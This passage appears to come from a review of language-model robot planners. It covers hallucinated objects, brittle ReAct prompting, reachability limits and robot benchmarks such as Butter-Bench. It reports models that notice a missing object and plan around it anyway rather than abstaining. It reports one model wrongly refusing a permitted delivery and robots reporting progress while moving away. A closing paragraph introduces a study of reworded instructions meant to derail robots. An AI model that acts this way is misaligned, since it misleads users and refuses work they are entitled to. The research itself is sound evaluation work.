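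The other answers substituted objects that were in the scene. Asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, one model turned on the shower. Asked to wax the dust off a vehicle, another removed dust from a bed and a door. These examples come from Claude and Gemini, the models with the lowest hallucination rates, and they count as free of hallucination because every object in them exists. A robot could carry them out, so they could do more damage than a plan that fails because its object is missing.

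Answers without invented objects were often wrong on ordinary tasks too. With the original VirtualHome prompts, only 16% to 33% of the goals in these answers matched the reference goals, and they included 50% to 71% of the reference goals.

A robot could also ask the user what to do. *OntoPlan* (2026) describes a planner that works from a structured description of a building. When asked to fetch a skateboard that wasn't there, the planner reported that it had found none and asked where else to look. It did the same for a missing chair. But when asked to fetch juice from the laundry room, which was also impossible, it planned to turn on a lamp. The test included only ten impossible instructions.

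### Do models miss the mismatch or plan anyway?

A model might invent a washing machine because it failed to use the list of objects. Or it might detect that the washing machine is missing and complete the plan anyway. Better scene descriptions would help with the first problem, but the second calls for a model that treats "no plan" as an acceptable answer.

The written reasoning of the two DeepSeek-R1 models contains examples of the second pattern. One noted that the washing machine wasn't listed, then decided to include it, reasoning that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it". Another wrote that it could not include a television that wasn't listed, then included it, switched on. In four of the six excerpts in HEAL, the model acknowledges that the object is not on the list. In a fifth, the model assumes that the missing television is probably on, without mentioning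 that it is missing. HEAL doesn't report how often either pattern occurred. One larger model acknowledged that there was no cat to pick up and stroke, then set the robot the goal of holding a pair of trousers.

The prompt may have encouraged some of these assumptions. The reasoning describes the listed objects as "relevant", which the VirtualHome prompt in *Structured Self-Consistency* defines as involved in carrying out the task. A model could take such a list to be incomplete and infer that a house where someone does laundry has a washing machine.

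HEAL's attempts to correct the plans are better evidence, because the researchers told the models about the mismatch. After each answer, they sent three small models one of two messages. One said only that the answer was inconsistent with the scene. The other named the invented objects and said they were not in the scene. Both asked the model to refine its answer, and neither mentioned that it could decline.

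| Missing objects that the model named, VirtualHome (%) | No feedback | General feedback | Objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors, Llama 3 8B | 60.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Distractors, Gemma 2 9B | 81.0 | 65.5 | 5.3 |
| Distractors, Qwen 14B | 72.7 | 47.7 | 0.3 |
| Contradiction, Llama 3 8B | 66.5 | 59.1 | 25.4 |
| Contradiction, Gemma 2 9B | 66.8 | 60.6 | 34.7 |
| Contradiction, Qwen 14B | 70.7 | 55.4 | 42.4 |

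The specific message almost eliminated distractors, which the models could drop and still have a plan. In a contradictory scene, the models couldn't plan the task without the missing objects, and they still named 25% to 42% of them. Some of these may have been newly invented objects that the message hadn't mentioned. But if the models had merely overlooked the list, they should have improved about as much in both tests.

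Overlooking the scene explains part of the problem, since naming the objects also reduced errors in contradictory scenes. In a small test with distractors, three vision-language models named absent objects 5 to 9 points less often when given a picture as well as the list.

Reasoning helped a lot on mazes but had mixed effects here. It more than halved Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate with synonyms in VirtualHome but nearly doubled its rate with contradictory scenes, from 18.4% to 36.0%. This fits the second explanation, because reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify a plan.

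Newer models have the same difficulty with photographs. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,250 images from robot datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, questioned or declined between 9.2% and 39.0% of the instructions. They did best when the instruction named an object missing from the picture, questioning or declining 41.3% of those on average. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort made it question or decline instructions less often.

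In 430 of its failures, GPT-5.4 invented a target. In another 287, it planned to search for the missing object and then act on it. Yeke and colleagues count both as errors, though a search is often sensible, because an object outside the photograph may be in a drawer.

They then added a prompt rule that presented abstaining as a valid response. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, the abstention rate rose from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model built for robot planning. This suggests that the models could often recognize a bad instruction but treated a plan as the expected output. The test can't rule out that the rule made them refuse more requests of every kind, because every instruction in it called for abstention and a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

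Together, these results favour the second explanation for much of the failure, particularly when nothing in the scene suits the task. The share it explains is unknown because these studies did not count how many invented objects followed an explicit acknowledgement that the object was missing.

### Changing the examples in AlfWorld

If models tend to complete familiar patterns, their success should also depend on the pattern in the prompt. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, tested this with ReAct, a popular prompting method from 2022. A ReAct prompt contains two worked examples in which short thoughts alternate with actions, and the LLM continues in the same style. Its developers reported that adding the thoughts raised the success rate of PaLM, a Google model, from 45% to 71% in AlfWorld.

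AlfWorld is a household simulator that works entirely in text. The model outputs a command such as "go to cabinet 1", and the simulator returns a description of what is there. Its six types of task include putting an object somewhere, heating it and cleaning it.

Bhambri and colleagues changed the position of the thoughts, their content and the examples. In one version, they put all the thoughts at the start. In another, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". In a third, they replaced the names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, while the task and the simulator kept the original names. In a fourth, they took both examples from a different type of task.

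| Success rate (%) | No thoughts | ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Placebo | Synonyms in examples | Both examples from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 6.6 |

The thoughts did not reliably help. GPT-4 did far better without them, and the three GPT models did better with all the thoughts at the start than with ReAct. The placebo made no clear difference to the GPT models, but it cut Claude's success rate by nearly 27 points, so the content of the thoughts mattered for Claude.

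Examples from another type of task reduced every model's success rate to below 7%, although the tasks share most of their actions. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two.

Replacing words in the examples with synonyms had a less consistent effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did much worse, but the other two models' drops were small enough that they could be due to chance. The paper describes Claude as severely affected, but it completed only four fewer tasks out of 60. Some of the replacements were also not true synonyms. An earlier version of the study, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), lists "microwave" becoming "oven" and "creditcard" becoming "amexcard". A model that copied such a name into a command would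 refer to an object the simulator doesn't have. Later tests on robot arms reword the request itself rather than the examples.

Format matters too. GPT-4o failed every AlfWorld task under every prompt because it added justifications to its commands, which the simulator could not process.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct succeeds because its examples closely resemble the task, not because of any reasoning in the thoughts. Performance collapsed when the examples were unrelated to the task, which supports this explanation of why the prompts work at all. But the similarity doesn't explain PaLM's original gain of 26 points, because the prompts with and without thoughts used the same examples. The thoughts produced no comparable gain in these four models, and the original comparison can't be repeated because Google has since withdrawn PaLM.

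## Commands that robot arms cannot carry out

If a plan includes a washing machine that doesn't exist, a program can catch the error by looking up the name in the list of objects. A command to move an arm to a point it can't reach contains only ordinary numbers, so finding the error takes a calculation.

For example, a flat arm might have two links, 0.4 m and 0.3 m long, and a base at (0, 0). Its hand is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 m from the base when the arm is fully stretched and 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 m away when it is folded back on itself. If the joints turn freely, the hand can reach a target (x, y) exactly when the target's distance from the base, d = √(x² + y²), is between 0.1 m and 0.7 m.

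| Target | Distance from the base | Cosine of the elbow angle | Reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4) | √0.41 = 0.64 m | 0.67 | Yes |
| (0.6, 0.5) | √0.61 = 0.78 m | 1.5 | No |

The text of the two commands differs by two digits. The third column comes from inverse kinematics, which gives the cosine of this arm's elbow angle as (d² − 0.4² − 0.3²) / (2 × 0.4 × 0.3), where d is the distance from the shoulder to the target. To reach the first target, the elbow must bend about 48° from straight. The second target has no solution because the formula gives a cosine above 1, which is impossible for any angle.

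A robot arm may be unable to move to a target even when the target is within its reach. The arm can reach (0.5, 0.4) with its elbow at about (0.380, 0.125) or (0.205, 0.343). A post at either point blocks one pose, and posts at both make the target unreachable. If the elbow must stay bent by at least 60°, the arm can't take either pose. The motors must also be able to produce the motion. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) therefore treats joint positions, collisions and dynamics (the speeds and forces involved) as separate restrictions.

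### Training a planner on reach and collisions

*Collision- and Reachability-Aware Multi-Robot Control with Grounded LLM Planners* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether LLMs respect such limits when they plan for several arms at once. Boxes lie on a grid, and arms mounted at the corners of the cells pass them along until each box reaches its target. At each step, the LLM gives coordinates for one or more arms and states whether each arm carries a box. Arms in the same step move at the same time.

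In the flat version, BoxNet2D, an arm can reach any point less than 1 unit from its base along each axis, which covers the four cells around it. The simulator rejects a plan if a target is out of reach, if arms or their paths cross, or if two boxes occupy the same point. BoxNet3D uses a physics simulator and a model of the UR5e, a commercial arm. Its prompt describes the reach as a band between 0.4 and 0.8 units from the base, like the ring around the two-link arm. A conventional search program had already found a solution to every test.

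The LLMs either wrote the whole plan at the start or wrote one step at a time, receiving the new positions after each step.

| Success rate (%) | 2D, whole plan | 2D, step by step | 3D, whole plan | 3D, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| o4-mini | 37 | 35 | 11 | 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on examples | 45 | 31 | 37 | 43 |
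| Qwen3-4B, examples and reinforcement learning | 87 | 75 | 45 | 53 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did best among the models without special training, but it failed 63% of the flat tasks when it wrote the whole plan. Ji and colleagues say that such models frequently order moves that are out of reach or cause collisions. But their paper reports only overall success, so the 63% also includes any plans that obeyed the physical rules but left a box in the wrong place. The models' prompt included the arm's reach limit and examples of points inside and outside that range.

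The researchers then trained two small models in two stages. In the first, the search program solved practice tasks, GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning that led to each solution, with explicit checks of reach and collisions, and the small models learned to imitate this reasoning. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model wrote eight plans for each flat task. A plan earned 1 point if it completed the task without breaking a physical limit, plus 0.1 for the correct format, minus a small penalty for unnecessary steps.

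Training scores each plan by taking its reward, subtracting the mean reward of all the plans for the same task, and dividing by their standard deviation. If two plans earn 1.1 and six earn 0.1, the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the good plans score about +1.7 and the bad ones about −0.6. If all eight plans fail, they all earn 0.1, and the model learns nothing about reach from that task. This probably explains why models that skipped the first stage quickly learned the format and then stopped improving.

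Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 14% to 87% in the flat version, but only from 15% to 45% when it wrote the whole plan in BoxNet3D. Ji and colleagues attribute the lower 3D scores to physical limits that the flat version leaves out. The flat version also makes reach easy to judge, because an arm's range ends exactly at the edges of cells and a model only has to identify the target's cell. The trained model still succeeded 87% of the time when the researchers shifted boxes and targets by up to 0.2 units along each axis. However, the original points lie 0.25 units from the nearest edges, so every shifted point stayed in its cell and within range of the same arms. In BoxNet3D, the centre of a cell is 0.78 units from an arm at its corner, just inside the 0.8 limit, so the model has to judge distances.

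Reinforcement learning may have made the model's checks more accurate rather than more frequent. Ji and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checks in the reasoning before and after this training. Reach checks rose from 9.1 to 10.1 per answer and collision checks from 7.4 to 8.2, while the success rate nearly doubled. The researchers also inserted a colliding move into the reasoning. The model trained with reinforcement learning identified the error and the model trained only on examples did not, though this was a demonstration rather than a measured test. After both training stages, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B succeeded in 58% of flat tasks with written reasoning and 39% without it.

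### Adding obstacles

*Navigating the Clutter* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, makes the task harder by adding fixed boxes and poles to the 3D simulation and using up to nine arms. One LLM, the task planner, decides where each arm should go. Another, the motion planner, lists waypoints around the obstacles. Conventional software then joins the waypoints with a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), which grows a tree of short random moves from the start until a branch reaches the target.

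With this motion planner, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort succeeded as task planner in 14% of attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro at low effort succeeded in 19%. A trained model with 4 billion parameters succeeded in 53%, or 62% when it could plan again after a failure.

Unreachable steps still ended 17% of the best system's attempts and accounted for nearly half of its failures. The prompts may have contributed, because a task planner could follow its instructions and still order an impossible move. The task planner's prompt allows points up to 0.9 units from the base along each horizontal axis, but the motion planner's prompt requires a straight-line distance below 0.8. A target 0.85 units away along both axes satisfies the task planner's rule but is 1.2 units from the base.

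Ji and colleagues also trained a motion planner to output joint angles directly, as a VLA outputs movements. With one arm and one obstacle, it succeeded in 78% of attempts, and most of its failures were infeasible motions. The waypoint planner succeeded in 92%, but it had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the output format may not account for the whole gap.

### Giving the model sizes and positions

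Another approach gives the LLM more geometric information without training it. Źróbek, Pulli and colleagues (2026) write in *Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning* that many LLM planners treat coordinates as "mere text", so they produce commands that are logical but physically impossible. They make this claim about earlier work and do not test it.

Their system divides the work between two prompts. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters receives the request in a ReAct prompt. The model can list the objects, pick one up, place it or release it. To place a banana to the left of a plate, it calls the second prompt, which contains the objects' names, positions, orientations and diameters, and a few worked examples. That prompt returns the coordinates. The positions come from a camera and two vision models, and the diameters come from stored 3D models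 of the objects.

Źróbek and colleagues tested 24 requests and had people judge the results.

| Type of request | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as placing one object beside another | 16 | 87.5% |
| General, such as preparing breakfast | 5 | 80% |
| Impossible | 3 | 100% |

These rates correspond to 21 successes in 24, or 87.5%, although the paper gives 86%. With so few requests, the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 97%. The tests also didn't include a single-prompt version, so they can't show whether the separate prompt helped.

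These 24 tests provide even less evidence about feasibility, because a placeholder program replaced the arm and only simulated the calls to pick and place objects. The placing prompt describes the objects but not the arm. In the two-link example, the prompt would include the target (0.6, 0.5) but not the link lengths needed to reject it.

Some of the coordinates varied widely. For "behind", the average variance was 0.76 m², or a standard deviation of 0.87 m, which is more than the full reach of the two-link arm. Źróbek and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to the vision models, since the LLM ran at a temperature of 0. They did not test the placing prompt on the physical robot, which only picked objects up. The robot's plans were correct in every trial, but the arm bumped another object while reaching for an apple.

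### Errors in robot programs since 2023

An impossible command can result from a wrong number or a wrong action. Chen and Huang (2023) made this distinction in *Forgetful Large Language Models*. They asked three LLMs to program a UR5 arm for a simple laboratory task: picking up a measuring cylinder, pouring its contents into a beaker and putting it back. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and LLaMA-2 each wrote ten programs, and all 30 failed.

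Factual errors, in which the program uses invented information, appeared in 29 programs. Some programs contained made-up dimensions for the cylinder and beaker, although the prompt supplied the real ones. Physical errors, in which the program includes an action that ruins the task, appeared in 28 programs. One program called the pouring function and then opened the gripper over the beaker, which would drop the cylinder.

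Telling the models to treat everything in the prompt as fact did not solve the problem. Chen and Huang then repeated the important constraints in the request and added a function that returned the dimensions. ChatGPT succeeded in six of ten attempts and LLaMA-2 in four. Bard succeeded in eight according to the paper's table of trials, but in 70% according to its text. Ten of the twelve remaining failures involved an undefined name, which Python reports when it reaches that line.

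By 2026, some models could write code to calculate the joint angles needed to reach a target. *BiGym 2.0* (2026) gave them a simulated humanoid robot without inverse-kinematics software, which normally does this calculation. In 24 of 27 programs, the model wrote its own numerical solver, using arm measurements recalled from its training data. Two of the seven measurements belonged to an earlier version of the robot, and one of these was off by 5 mm. These errors resemble Chen and Huang's factual errors but had much smaller consequences. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5's program used such a solver, while GPT-6 Astra's moved the shoulder joints according to the target's position in a camera image. Both succeeded in all 100 test arrangements.

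The older errors persist in smaller models. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) lists programs that refer to a drawer missing from the scene, call functions that don't exist, or send the arm to unreachable objects and blocked points. Frontier models have trouble with physical execution too. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), three of four models followed instructions almost perfectly, but all four got their lowest scores on general manipulation. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) reports that three frontier models had success rates of 18% to 35% on its easier tasks with fixed arms, and none solved any of its main test tasks.

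### What each remedy guarantees

| Remedy | Guarantee | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | Any command in which the model ignores or misapplies the rule |
| Training on feasibility | None for an individual plan | The bad plans that the trained model still writes |
| Feedback after a failed check | The model receives the error and can try again | Errors the check misses, or a new plan that is also bad |
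| External motion planner | Every accepted path obeys the limits the software checks | Anything missing from its model of the robot and scene, or a feasible path to the wrong place |

A prompt can give the model information such as an arm's reach, but nothing checks whether the model uses it. Training raises the success rate but does not identify which plans will fail. Even at an 87% success rate, about one plan in eight fails, and it may look as sound as the others. Ji and colleagues did not test their trained models on arms with a different reach, so a model might need retraining for a new arm.

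Feedback to the LLM works best when it identifies why a plan failed. *Kinodynamic Task and Motion Planning using VLM-guided and Interleaved Sampling* (2025) distinguishes four failures: no joint positions that reach the goal, a collision at the goal, no collision-free path, and a faulty grasp or release. The system in *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) can turn a failure into a new rule, for instance that one arm can't reach the knife holder. The LLM could still write another infeasible plan, so the robot is protected only if it rejects every plan that fails the feasibility check.

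*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found that checking the feasibility of each step as the LLM proposed it was more reliable than checking only complete plans, which failed when there were many possible plans and few were feasible. The step-by-step method multiplies the LLM's score by an estimate of feasibility, much as SayCan does, but it also predicts how the step will change the scene.

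An external motion planner gives the strongest guarantee, though only for the limits it includes. The collision check in *RoboCritics* (2026) compares a box around the gripper with nearby objects, so it would miss the two-link arm's elbow hitting a post. The reach check in *RAM* (2026) determines whether a joint solution exists but ignores obstacles. *FARO* (2026) filtered plans from GPT-5.5 and rarely rejected one that was feasible under a full motion calculation, but its filter leaves out dynamics, so it can accept a plan that requires more force than the robot can produce.

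Motion planners can also reject feasible plans. RRT searches at random, so it may run out of time before finding a path that exists. In the tests with obstacles, GPT-5 succeeded in 4% of attempts when RRT had to find the whole path and in 14% when the motion planner supplied waypoints. A more exhaustive search avoids some of these failures but takes longer. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the search program took an average of 580 seconds to plan and simulate a task, compared with 49 seconds for their best LLM system.

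## Language models on real robots: butter delivery and a mechanical puzzle

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tests LLMs on office deliveries using a robot without an arm. The robot never has to grasp anything, so out-of-reach objects are not a source of impossible commands. The researchers work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems on practical jobs such as running vending machines. Many robots pair an LLM that decides what to do with a VLA that moves the body, and the researchers wanted to measure the LLM alone.

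### The robot and its six tasks

The robot was a TurtleBot 4, a low wheeled machine built on a base from iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners. It has a stereo camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to walls and furniture. Its standard software builds a map, tracks the robot's position on it, plans paths and avoids obstacles.

The LLM chose one command at a time, in a loop like ReAct's. It could drive a given distance, turn by a given angle or go to a pair of coordinates on the map. Other commands let it leave or return to the charging dock, wait, check the battery, take a photo, view the map and exchange messages with people in the office. After each movement it received camera images and annotated maps from the start and end of the movement, plus an image for every second of driving.

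| Task | What the robot had to do |
|---|---|
| Search | Drive to the exit and stop near some delivered packages |
| Infer | Say which package probably contains butter (one bag has a snowflake and the words "keep refrigerated") |
| Absence | Take butter to a person who is not at the marked desk, notice this, and ask or keep looking |
| Wait | Deliver butter and stay until the person confirms taking it |
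| Plan | Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres |
| Full delivery | Fetch butter from the kitchen, deliver it and return to the dock within 15 minutes |

Each model attempted each task five times. Three people also did the tasks, steering the robot through a web page with the same commands. They did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Success rate (%) | Search | Infer | Absence | Wait | Plan | Full delivery | Average |
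|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 27 |
| Grok 4 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

The gap between the best model and the people is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the top five models is less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and Grok 4 in 7, a difference of 17 percentage points with a margin of error of about 23. The scores for single tasks are even less certain, because a model that fails five times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 52%.

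Some scores also look inconsistent. Grok 4 never waited for confirmation in the Wait task, but it completed two full deliveries, which required waiting for confirmation in the kitchen. The human operators' 67% on Wait fits two successes among three people, but another passage of the paper gives 50%. Sharrock and colleagues acknowledge that the messaging set-up was difficult even for people, so the models' 10% on that task does not measure their social understanding alone. In one run, Grok 4 announced the delivery and left for the dock six seconds later.

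Gemini ER 1.5 is a version of Gemini that Google trained further for reasoning about physical scenes. It scored lower than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training does not seem to improve practical intelligence much. The comparison is inconclusive because the difference is four attempts out of 30 and Google has not said which Gemini model ER 1.5 started from, though its response times resemble those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. ER 1.5 also failed three full deliveries by asking too many questions, which has little to do with spatial reasoning.

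### Lost while turning, and aimed at walls

In one failed attempt at the Infer task, Claude Opus 4.1 identified three packages in its first photo, including the correct bag. It turned 45° right for a better view, decided that it had overshot, and turned 90° left twice, which left it facing 135° to the left of its starting direction. It then wrote "I'm lost!" and headed back to the dock. Turning 45° left after the first turn would have brought back the view of all three packages.

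Claude failed partly because it didn't keep track of its own commands, which it could have added up to work out its heading without looking at a picture. Scoring this as a complete failure is harsh, though, because Claude already suspected the right bag and was checking. GPT-5 took a photo, drove 0.2 metres closer and named the bag.

In the Plan task, the models had to break a long trip into short moves. They repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the kitchen and ignored the walls in between. When these moves failed, the robot sometimes drifted around the corner to within 4 metres of the kitchen, close enough to reach it in one more move. Sharrock and colleagues therefore attributed Claude's 60% to luck rather than skill.

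The researchers had planned to test only the full delivery, with the 4-metre limit in force. The models failed at the driving so consistently that their later steps couldn't be tested, so the researchers dropped the limit from everything except the Plan task. Without it, the LLM can name a distant destination and leave the route to the robot's navigation software. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each completed 40% of full deliveries without the limit and 0% of the Plan attempts with it. Their successful deliveries are therefore weak evidence that they could find a way through the office themselves.

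Some mistakes concerned the robot's body. In early tests, models drove it down the stairs. After the researchers told them the robot had wheels, they began to avoid stairs but often confused stairs with ramps. One model drove closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning and went over the edge. Llama 4 Maverick underestimated what the robot could do. It declined to fetch butter because the robot had no arms, although its instructions explained that people would put things on the robot's tray.

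The human participants' results show that the camera, map and commands provided enough information for these tasks, but not why the models used it badly. A model that aims at a wall may have misread the map, or read it correctly and failed to plan around the wall. Butter-Bench supplied the map only as an image. A text version can make a large difference, as it did for the Claude models in Rodríguez Salgado's maze tests.

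The paper sorts the failures into five types, including spatial reasoning and visual comprehension, but it bases this on the models' written reasoning. It lists only social understanding as a weakness for Claude, the model that got lost while turning, and only visual comprehension for GPT-5, which failed every Plan attempt.

### Robot tests with 2026 models

Later tests used different robots and tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly with Butter-Bench's. Andon Labs moved on to drones with Drone-Bench, a test it developed with Anthropic in which a model has to find and follow a target.

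The closest successor is a set of eleven navigation tasks in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July. The model steers a simulated four-legged robot by setting its speed and rate of turn, and a separate trained policy moves the legs. Claude Mythos Preview got the highest combined score, 54 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 38 and 40 whether or not it reasoned before acting. On text maps and mazes, by contrast, success depended on reasoning.

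One of these tasks separates planning from perception, which Butter-Bench could not do. The model gets a simple overhead map of an L-shaped hallway but no camera, and must write every movement command before the robot starts. Models generally struggled on the first attempt, so perception can't be the only problem. Practice runs on the same hallway helped, and Mythos Preview did well after one. On a longer course, neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed any attempt, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues infer that the models had learned one sequence of commands rather than how to plan.

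The researchers also gave the models extra information during the camera tasks. A heat map of distances, laid over the camera image, made little difference and slightly hurt the stronger models. Claude Opus 4.1 had lost track of the robot's heading in front of the packages, and a line of text giving the heading in degrees helped in every configuration they tested.

On a real robot dog, the errors resembled those of 2025. The models had to find a table about 25 feet (7.6 metres) behind the robot and walk up to it. Older models drifted off course and reported getting closer while they were moving away. Grok 4.1 Fast headed for the table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly judged that a bin was safely to the left and walked into it. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors using vision alone. These physical trials were few and informal.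 In June, Anthropic reported that its latest models still struggled to move a beach ball precisely with a robot dog.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after these tests. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the model using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with impressive results after five iterations. An OpenAI employee set up the demonstration, which has no reported success rate and didn't require the model to find its way around a building.

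### A puzzle whose parts block one another

Giving a model exact information about the scene should eliminate perception errors, leaving only reasoning errors. Zenkri and Brock (2026) did this in *Probing an Embodied LLM* with a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle that researchers also give to cockatoos, raccoons and mice. Their lockbox is a wooden panel with four joints: two sliding bars and two rotating levers. Each joint has two positions, so the puzzle has 16 possible arrangements. The aim is to move one particular lever, but the solver has to discover which joints block others.

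Suppose the target lever turns only when a bar is out, and the bar slides only when the other lever is up. A solver might try the target lever and then the bar, and find both stuck. After raising the other lever, it can slide the bar out and turn the target lever. The solver succeeds because it takes a failed move to mean only that the joint is stuck in the current arrangement, and tries the joint again after something has changed.

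At each step, the LLM, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1, named a joint, and a robot arm with a soft hand tried to move it. The LLM had 20 steps per trial and received one of three kinds of input: a camera image, a camera image with depth, or a text description of the exact position of every joint. The researchers ran ten trials with each kind of input, all from the same starting arrangement. For comparison, they also ran a program based on how people solve such puzzles, and gave it the exact positions.

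| | Final success rate | Steps needed to reach 80% | Outcomes misread per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, camera image | 80% | 11 | 21.7% |
| o1, image with depth | 80% | Not stated | 26.8% |
| o1, exact positions | 80% | 15 | 4.9% |
| Program, exact positions | 100% | 9 | Not applicable |

Zenkri and Brock describe o1 as performing best with plain images and worst with exact positions. The difference is in speed, since o1 succeeded in eight of ten trials with each of the three inputs. The speed difference is also uncertain, because the 80% mark is the step by which eight of the ten trials had succeeded, so the figures of 11 and 15 steps each depend on a single trial.

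After each action, o1 had to describe what had happened. When it was given exact positions, it needed only to compare two short descriptions, yet it got the outcome wrong six times, in four of the ten trials. Neither the camera nor the arm can explain these errors. Zenkri and Brock think o1 most likely hallucinated changes that contradicted its input.

The apparent advantage of images may not extend to other models. Berman and colleagues replaced camera images with text descriptions of the scene in some tests. Older Claude models did better with the text, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. However, the descriptions were not exact because another model had written them.

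### Do false reports break repeated loops?

Zenkri and Brock considered two reasons why images might help. An image could contain clues about which part blocks which, or the model could misread the image and try something new as a result. They favoured the second explanation and tested it in a simulation.

The simulated puzzle had the same number of joints and the same kind of interlocking, but no camera or arm. The model received exact positions, but the reported outcome of its last action was reversed with a set probability, so a bar that had stayed put might be reported as having moved. Only the reports differed between conditions, so the simulation can show whether false reports affect success.

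With correct reports, the model succeeded in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%). Success peaked when 40% of reported outcomes were reversed, at about 2.85 times that rate, which corresponds to 20 of 30 trials. The difference of 43 percentage points has a margin of error of about 23 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though 40% was the best of six noise levels.

The ratio sounds large partly because the starting point was low. A model that succeeds 80% of the time can improve by a factor of 1.25 at most. The low starting point also reflects the simulation's use of the older GPT-4o to save money, whereas o1 had solved 80% of the physical trials. Zenkri and Brock therefore present the simulation as evidence for a plausible mechanism, not as a direct explanation of what o1 did.

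The proposed mechanism is a repetitive action loop. When a blocked joint doesn't move, the next description is identical to the last one, so the model has no new information that would lead it to choose differently. It may keep trying the same joints until it runs out of steps. A false report changes the description and can break the loop.

The false reports probably did not help the model work out how the puzzle was built. A yes-or-no report that is wrong with probability p carries at most 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information, which is 1 bit when p is 0 and about 0.03 bits when p is 0.4. GPT-4o thus did best when each report carried almost no information on its own, which suggests that it benefited from trying more varied actions.

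The evidence about loops is weaker. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions occurred at least twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when the reports were correct. At 40% noise, the share was about 26% lower, or roughly 59% if the reduction is relative and 54% if it is in percentage points. Across the experiment, more loops went with less success (correlation −0.69).

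This correlation could arise even if loops did no harm. A trial ends when the model succeeds, so failed trials are longer and offer more chances to repeat a sequence. With only four joints, repetition is also hard to avoid. A 20-step trial contains 120 pairs of non-overlapping three-action sequences, and if the model chose actions at random, each pair would match with probability 1/64. Since matches tend to cluster, about three-quarters of such trials would contain a loop by this definition, which is not far below GPT-4o's 80%.

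A more direct test would leave the reports correct and prevent the model from repeating a sequence. If success rose by a similar amount, loops would be the likely cause. Comparing GPT-4o with a player that picked joints at random would also help show whether its 23.3% was better or worse than guessing. The study included neither test and covered only two OpenAI models and one puzzle layout. Zenkri and Brock note that newer models may behave differently.

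Whether or not loops were the reason, GPT-4o failed 23 of 30 trials in which the reports were correct and no camera or arm was involved. The descriptions did not state which joints blocked which, so the model had to infer this from its own attempts. The program based on human strategies started with the same kind of description and solved the physical puzzle every time.

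## Rewording instructions to two early robot systems

*On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics*, by Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues, is an early measurement of how much a robot's success depends on the wording of a request. They first posted it in February 2024 as *On the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* and last revised it in March 2025. Their tests use VIMA-Bench, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which an arm moves blocks, letters and containers. They reworded the instruction in some tests and altered the camera image in others.

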